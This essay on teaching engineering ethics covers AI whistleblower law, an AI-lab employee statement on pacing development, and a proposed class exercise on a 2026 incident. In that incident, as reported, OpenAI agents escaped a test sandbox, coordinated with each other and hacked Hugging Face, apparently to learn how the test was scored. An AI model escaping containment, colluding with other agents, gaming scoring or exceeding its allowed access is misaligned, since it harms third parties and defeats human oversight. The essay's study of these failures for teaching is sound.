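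SB 53 probably covers the tester's kind of job, since she checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but whether it would protect her depends on what those requests are. She might have a good case if someone could use the untested languages to obtain instructions for a biological weapon. She probably wouldn't if a teenager could use them to obtain advice on self-harm, even if that harm were much more likely.

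The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, sets a lower threshold. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and warned a government body, and write that it is unclear whether present law would have given that employee any protection.

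According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker whose company retaliated could win reinstatement and double back pay. Unlike the programme for people who report securities fraud, the bill offers no financial reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sources disagree about whether the bill covers contractors. Legal 500 lists them among the people it would protect, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that extension to a similar amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

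Even under a good law, an employee would still have to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, acknowledge that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, perhaps including this one. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

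A separate House proposal could also affect SB 53. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections, and then split it into several bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, cites Trahan's office as saying the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This could leave employees in California with stronger or weaker protections, depending on what Congress includes in the final text.

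Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for safety rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

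### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the most advanced work.

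The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause but wanted companies to have the option of one later, with a third party to support it. This request is macroethical in Herkert's sense because no engineer or company can make the decision alone.

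The statement had 1,134 signatures by the evening of the first day, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Boaz Barak, who taught the Harvard course and works at OpenAI, signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Public agreement among so many employees of rival companies is remarkable, but because their bosses also signed, the statement is weaker evidence that employees can challenge an employer. OpenAI also welcomed the idea in a company statement quoted in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

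Another employee letter in 2026 expressed more direct disagreement. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so the signatories were asking them to reject terms they might have wanted to accept.

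Several companies moved towards slower development in the two months after "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the promise. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. By December OpenAI was letting evaluators in, in at least some form, according to the newsletter *AI #197*. Amodei had also published a second essay by then, on what legislation should contain.

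The statement may have made these steps easier, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had shaken even Altman, who said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work. OpenAI's later pause followed new disclosures about its agents. The signatories had addressed the US government, which chose self-policing by the companies over new regulation.

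Four people who pay for AI chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Whatever its merits, the claim gives companies another reason to want the government to organise any slowdown.

### Which function is better served

Engineers currently have more support for speaking out collectively than protection for reporting problems, much as Herkert found in professional societies two decades ago. An employee of a large AI company can sign a public statement with fairly little risk, especially if the chief executive has signed it too. She has much less help if she wants to report that her own team skipped a test. Unlike open letters, SB 53 has legal force, but it protects only certain employees and covers only reports of catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act itself.

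Weak protection also limits what employees can say together. Nearly a quarter of the signatures in the July copy of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, even though the statement criticised no company and several executives had signed it. Some anonymous signatories may have wanted privacy, but others may have feared for their careers.

Outsiders also can't learn from a general statement what is going wrong at a particular company. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI employees had warned of poorly supervised model tests, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. A regulator deciding whether to trust a company's tests would need to hear such warnings early, from the people who gave them.

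Jacob Coxon, a signatory and Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, eventually went much further than the statement. He resigned in early September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His resignation attracted wide attention, but he could no longer object from inside. An employee who wants to stay and raise a specific problem needs confidential advice first, and the IEEE hotline offered that for a year. A professional society could offer it again to AI developers, including those whose jobs SB 53 doesn't cover, if its leaders were willing to risk lawsuits and disputes with employers.

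## Teaching both levels together, with one AI incident worked through

An engineer can get help from a confidential adviser only if she notices a problem and thinks it is her place to raise it. To do that, she has to see how her own tasks connect with how her company affects other people. Several university teachers have built courses around this connection, and some measured what students learned.

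### Four formats at Arizona State

Herkert helped to run one of the more careful of these projects. With a grant from the US National Science Foundation, a team at Arizona State University spent three years teaching both levels to graduate students in science and engineering. Herkert, Wetmore and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating Microethics and Macroethics in Graduate Science and Engineering Education*, set out plans for four formats:

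1. A separate course on how science and engineering affect society. The team wanted to offer three credits, but graduate students found it hard to justify so much time to themselves or their supervisors, so the team cut it to one. Chemistry students could take it instead of an unpopular compulsory seminar.
2. Ethics inside a required science course. In a doctoral programme in biological design, a science policy researcher with a PhD in chemistry attended every class in the autumn. When a visiting scientist discussed animal testing, for example, the researcher could bring in the public debate about it. A colleague taught microethics in five sessions.
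3. A course on the responsible conduct of research. The team first planned online modules, but the final version combined online work with classes in person.
4. Discussions in the laboratory with existing research groups. The team hoped to influence what a group decided together, as well as what each member thought.

The project began with a three-day workshop for about 20 people, who agreed that there is no firm line between the two levels. They saw some value in teaching the levels separately at first, but thought graduates would eventually have to deal with both at once. They argued most about assessment. Some distrusted quantitative tests, and others doubted that the planned tests would measure what students learned about the wider society.

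In *Microethics and Macroethics in Graduate Education for Scientists and Engineers*, Canary, Herkert and colleagues (2012) classed data management and conflicts of interest as microethics, and military research and sustainability as macroethics. All four formats covered these topics, so the team could ask every group the same questions. They also compared these students with a control group who had taken none of the four.

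In *Assessing Ethics Education in Programs and Centers*, Canary and Herkert report that students gained knowledge of professional standards and improved in both noticing ethical issues and ethical judgement. Students in the part-online course had the highest final scores on all three measures, but only the difference in knowledge was statistically significant. About a third of participants thought a combination of teaching methods worked best.

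The team found an improvement in judgement on only one of three tests, the Engineering and Sciences Issues Test, which uses problems from technical work. It found none on a general test of moral judgement or on its own questions. The engineering test may be more sensitive to what these students had studied, but a single improvement across three tests could also be due to chance.

A more basic limit is that every format covered both levels, and the control group had none of this teaching. The project is therefore evidence that a short course can cover both levels and that students learn something from it, but not that they learn more than they would from a good course on one level. The formats also had different teachers and students, so the part-online course may have done well for reasons unrelated to its format.

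The team also asked students before and after the courses how they saw their role in society. National Communication Association's *Engaging Students in “Big Picture” Ethics* quotes one early answer: "As a lab scientist I go in, do work, go home." That student thought social problems were for other people and committees to worry about. After the courses, some answers were still mainly about the student's own goals, but some students now mentioned possible uses of their research, and some thought they should explain their findings to the public so that people could take part in political debate. These new themes don't show how many students held each view.

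Students found open discussion more engaging than slides or online modules, and they valued case studies. This is a little surprising given the high scores in the part-online course. Perhaps its in-person classes accounted for most of those scores, or perhaps students don't always enjoy the teaching they learn most from.

Many universities rely entirely on CITI, a national online programme, for graduate ethics training. It had no module on the social responsibilities of researchers, so the Arizona State team wrote one. An online module can reach far more students than a laboratory discussion, but this one was too short for the team to test students before and after it.

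### Guided cases at Toronto

Another way to combine the levels is to change the cases. *Equity as Rebar* (Rottmann and Reeve, 2020) describes a University of Toronto project in which researchers interviewed 15 engineers, each about an ethical dilemma from their career, and turned each dilemma into a case. The researchers had planned to write microethical cases and leave the social consequences for class discussion. But all 15 engineers moved back and forth between what they should do and larger issues such as sustainability, racism or the effects of foreign aid. Engineers who agree to talk about a dilemma may be more reflective than most, but their accounts suggest that a realistic case doesn't need an extra lesson on society.

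In a survey, 112 students rated the workshops based on these cases much higher than their earlier ethics teaching. On a scale from 0 to 10, the workshops averaged 7.5 for engagement and 8.6 for authenticity, compared with 4.5 and 5.9 for the earlier teaching. For most of these students, the earlier teaching had been a first-year lecture course for 800 people on plagiarism, the professional code and engineering failures. Rottmann and Reeve acknowledge that the comparison lacked a true control group, because the students were now older and in smaller, more active classes. The survey also did not test what the students had learned.

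One workshop in March 2018 went badly. The case was about Robin, an intern who overheard a colleague, Frank, describe the women at their office as too small a dating pool. Near the end, a student whom Rottmann and Reeve call Peter said Frank had done nothing wrong and asked whether the instructors wanted to restrict his freedom of speech. Two other men supported him. A woman replied that she went to work for interesting projects, "not to find a boyfriend". The instructors did not intervene before the class ran out of time.

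Rottmann and Reeve concluded that three hours was too short, and that an open-ended case can lead students to think every answer is equally defensible. They now recommend guiding the analysis and adding exercises in careful listening. In this case, a teacher could point out that students had earlier described many similar incidents, such as men repeatedly asking them out during lab work or teammates always expecting them to take notes. Frank's remark may look trivial on its own, but it adds to a pattern that can push women out of engineering, and a class that considers only Frank and Robin would miss that pattern.

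Guidance has a drawback too. Rottmann and Reeve work from a theory of social justice that treats unequal outcomes between groups as evidence of discrimination, and a student who rejects the theory may hear the guidance as political instruction. A teacher can reduce this problem by requiring students to consider certain facts and people without requiring them to reach a certain conclusion. It is also unclear how well the guided version works, because the survey took place several years before the episode that led to that version.

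### Cases about the student's own job

Some teachers expect fiction to connect the two levels because it can show how a private decision affects a whole society. *Untold Stories of Future Engineers*, a study by Sara Andersson and Eva Brodin, tested this idea in an optional online course at a Swedish university. A literary scholar taught the course using science fiction such as the film *Gattaca*, in which employers select people by their genes. Andersson and Brodin observed five workshops, read the students' written work and interviewed the teacher and four students. Nine students took part in the study, and six finished the course.

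*Untold Stories of Future Engineers* reports that students considered both levels, but separately. When they discussed a story, they usually concentrated on what a character should do. When they discussed the real world, they asked about society, for instance who would control a technology that recorded people's memories. They rarely discussed engineers, either as individuals or as a profession. They wrote "we" to mean members of society or users of technology, even though most were about to become engineers.

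One student wrote a story about a computer engineering student who builds an illegal sentient AI to win a competition. In a commentary, the writer noted that the character had broken the law, overestimated her own knowledge and ignored a democratic decision to limit AI. Because the character worked alone, the writer didn't have to consider a manager, a deadline or a colleague who disagreed. The writer said in an interview that they expected real engineering to be quite different, with each person doing a small part of the work inside a large organisation.

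The interviews suggest a deeper reason for the gap. One student had interned in industry and believed companies gave ethical questions to other staff while engineers did their assigned tasks. Another planned to run computer simulations in plasma physics and didn't think much could go wrong. A third, whose research involved genetic modification, saw a much closer connection to a story about altered cells.

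The teacher had chosen not to make students discuss their own values, so that nobody would have to reveal something personal, and most assignments didn't ask about their future work. Andersson and Brodin think teachers should ask about it directly. Nine students in one course are too few to show that this would help, but the advice takes little effort to follow. Science fiction about AI makes it especially easy for a class to spend an hour on the rights of a sentient machine without mentioning anyone who works at an AI company.

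The Quantum Ethics Project, a volunteer network that writes teaching materials about quantum technology, centres its teaching on the student's future job. According to *A Holistic Approach to Quantum Ethics Education*, its curriculum uses individual agency to link the two levels. In one case, a quantum computing researcher must decide whether to accept money from an investor interested in climate change. Reliable quantum computers may arrive too late to prevent the worst damage to the climate, and the money could instead support measures that cut emissions now. Making this individual choice well requires some view about how society should spend its limited time and money.

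The worksheet for each case has four tasks, based on a psychological model of ethical behaviour. Students identify the people and interests involved, choose a course of action, consider the harm of doing nothing, and look for obstacles to carrying out their choice. The last task would have been useful in the Swedish course, because it makes students consider managers and incentives. The project also warns that students can use better ethical reasoning to justify what they already wanted to do, especially when money or a career is at stake. For example, a researcher who needs funding might be more easily persuaded by the argument for accepting it.

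The evidence for this approach is thin so far. In March 2023 the project tried two of its cases in a one-hour workshop with master's students at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. Afterwards one student wrote in an anonymous poll that "there is often something you can do as an individual", even when somebody else is officially responsible. The project calls the poll responses anecdotal.

### Students as people who decide

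McAninch's proposal supports this kind of exercise. It would have students consider macroethical problems from the point of view of someone who has to decide, and place microethical problems in their social setting. A student who approaches the future of AI only as a spectator can recommend that "society" be more careful without working out who would have to do what.

McAninch mentions a company that faced such a decision, the last American producer of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that prisons used in executions. The company stopped making the drug in 2011 because of concerns about that use. Spectators could argue about whether the death penalty is wrong, but a manager at the company would have to form a view on that and then decide whether to stop making a legitimate medical product or look for a way to control who bought it.

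One difficulty with this approach is that many macroethical problems are collective action problems, as McAninch acknowledges. A student who plays one engineer can't decide how a country should regulate AI, and may come away thinking that the right individual choice would be enough. A teacher can deal with this by giving students several roles and limiting each role to its real powers. An engineer could refuse to run a test, for instance, but only a legislature could require every company to report a failed one.

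### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suits this kind of exercise. The company was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models escaped the environment that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a highly capable research model used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and their actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

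OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. The models were running as agents, copies that each worked through a task without a person directing every step. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although each should have been working alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

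The main dates, all in 2026, are as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that later led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some of its training |
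| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports |

The following exercise is an untested proposal. It would suit an AI safety course that already has a class on testing models, because students would know why companies run such tests. Someone with a policy background could join the technical instructor, as in Arizona State's second format.

1. The teacher divides the class into four groups: the engineer who sets up the test, her team, the company's leaders and the public authorities.
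2. Each group receives only the facts that people in its role could have known before the attack. Otherwise, students will treat the attack as more predictable than it was.
3. Each group writes down what it owes to other people, what it still needs to find out and what it will do.
4. The teacher reveals the dates one at a time, and the groups may change their decisions.
5. Each group passes its final decision to another group, which has to say whether that decision would have changed its own.

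Students can answer every question below from a short description of the test and its safeguards, without technical details of how the models got out.

### The engineer and the team

The first group should work with an invented engineer, because guessing at a real engineer's conduct would be unfair. She knows that the test measures skill at hacking and that the models will run with reduced safeguards. There is good reason to reduce them, since testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every dangerous task. If she cancels the test, the company may later release a dangerous model without knowing it.

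She owes care to people outside the company who might suffer if the test went wrong. Under Herkert's standard of care, someone who tests a model's hacking skills should consider that it might use them on the wrong target. She could ask who would get the alarm if that happened, and whether that person had the authority to stop the test at night or on a weekend.

She might also ask whether safeguards that block a model's actions are separate from those that only raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the protective systems in its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. Testers may need to switch off a system that makes a model refuse a task, but they have much less reason to do without one that alerts people to what the model is doing.

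Halfway through, the teacher can tell this group that similar models have already broken out of testing environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Some students who were willing to run the test will probably want to delay it. They should then consider whether the engineer would have heard about those signs, and from whom.

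That question belongs to the second group. The team owes the engineer the information she needs, and it owes outsiders a check of the whole test as well as its parts. If one person notices odd behaviour in May and another designs a test in July, both can work carefully and still fail to prevent the attack. This is called the problem of many hands. The team could require everyone to record any escape in one place and forbid new tests until somebody has read the record.

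Students should distinguish between a warning that nobody noticed and one that somebody noticed and ignored. Better monitoring may solve the first problem. The second could have several causes, such as a deadline, confusion about who was in charge, or an engineer who had learned that managers didn't welcome bad news. A team's new record-keeping system would help little if executives dismissed what people wrote in it, as OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed warnings about poorly supervised tests.

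A supervisor who looked at only one of the 1,200 agents might have found nothing alarming, even though hundreds were taking part in an attack. The team therefore also has to decide who will watch what the agents do together. The team can't shift the blame to the agents, since people chose to run them.

### The company

The company's leaders could have known more than any one engineer, because they could collect information from every team. They also owed something to Hugging Face, which bore the risk of a test it had no say in. This makes the case harder than one in which a company risks only its own money or equipment.

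After the attack, OpenAI did several things that students could reasonably expect of it. It disclosed that it was responsible the day after reaching that conclusion itself. OpenAI (2026) states that it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, early in its response. In its technical report, OpenAI admitted the missed warnings and set out a plan to strengthen security, monitor the models' reasoning, improve their training and centralise the response to future incidents.

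The outside review had a narrower scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack, but the behaviour had first appeared in May. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks, when the company might have prevented the attack. The group playing the leaders should decide which dates it would let outsiders examine and explain its choice to the other groups.

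On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Students may wonder why a company would stop training models when the accident happened during a test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI regarded the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. If the test's security were the only fault, stronger barriers might be enough. But if training had also produced models inclined to behave this way, more of the same training could make the problem worse.

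Whether two weeks was long enough depends on what OpenAI changed in that time. Another of its agents got past restrictions during training on 20 September, and the company then announced a broader pause. The changes made during the first pause may still have prevented other failures, but the second incident is a reason to ask what a company should have to demonstrate before it resumes. In September OpenAI said it would restart only when confident it had additional safeguards. The leaders' group could write a more exact condition and say who outside the company would check it.

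A company that pauses also loses time while its competitors continue, which is why the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the government's help. The group can acknowledge this pressure without treating it as an excuse. OpenAI paused on its own, so a company in this position evidently has some freedom to act.

### Public authorities

Governments have a duty to protect people and companies that a private test could harm. They probably knew very little about this test before the attack, since they depended largely on what OpenAI chose to tell them. An employee who wanted to warn them would also have had uncertain legal protection. This group therefore has to think about how it would learn of a danger, as well as what it would do about it.

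The response in the following months was limited. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. The companies' accord with President Trump at the end of that month was not enforceable in court.

Students in this group could draft a short law. Many will probably suggest that companies must report an attack by their own models within a day of discovering it. This would have changed little, because OpenAI disclosed its role one day after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible. A law that also covered earlier escapes, including those that harmed nobody, might have given a regulator several weeks' notice. It would still depend on the company noticing the escape, so the group might also require monitoring.

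The group then gives its law to the engineer. She might now have a legal reason to insist on an alarm system, and her manager would find it harder to refuse. But if the law required a long report for every harmless fault, her team might start describing escapes as something else. The students playing legislators can revise the law after hearing how people might respond to it, which a lecture on AI policy would rarely let them do.

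### What a discussion of one level leaves out

A class that discussed only the engineer might conclude that she should have refused to run the test without better monitoring. That could be right, but it doesn't explain the warnings from earlier weeks. As in the Uber case, a replacement would have worked under the same conditions. The class would also assume that a company may run such a test whenever it likes, and that Hugging Face has to accept the risk.

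If the class discussed only the societal level, students might blame competition between AI companies and recommend stricter laws. They would learn little about the weeks in which someone at OpenAI could have connected the warnings, delayed a test or called a colleague. Any law would also depend on employees to recognise an escape, record it accurately and tell someone.

The earlier questions about who acts, who is answerable, what to judge and where the remedy lies have mixed answers here. The engineer could repair a single test, her team could check how the parts fit together, and only a government could apply a rule to every developer. A student who plays only one role may overlook the other remedies, so the groups exchange their decisions at the end.

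The class should also allow disagreement about how serious the incident was. One student may see it as an early sign that people are losing control of AI, and another as a security failure that the company found, admitted and began to fix. The public facts don't settle that dispute, and Peter's class in Toronto is a reminder to leave enough time for it. A teacher can ask each student what further evidence would change their mind.

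### How a teacher could test the exercise

None of the four teaching projects described here tested an exercise on an AI accident, so their results offer only indirect support for this one. A better test would fill the gap left by the Arizona State project. A university that teaches the same course to several classes could randomly assign some to discuss only the engineer, some to discuss only the company and government, and some to work through all the roles. Each version would need the same amount of time and equally skilled teachers.

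A few weeks later, all the students would analyse an unfamiliar case from outside AI, so that they couldn't simply repeat what they had said about Hugging Face. A chemical leak involving a plant operator, a safety team, company directors and a regulator would do. Markers who didn't know which version a student had taken could look in each answer for a practical step for someone at the plant and a change that only the company or the government could make. They should also check whether the student explained how either would help the other, because a student can earn full marks on a simple checklist by listing remedies at both levels without seeing any connection between them.
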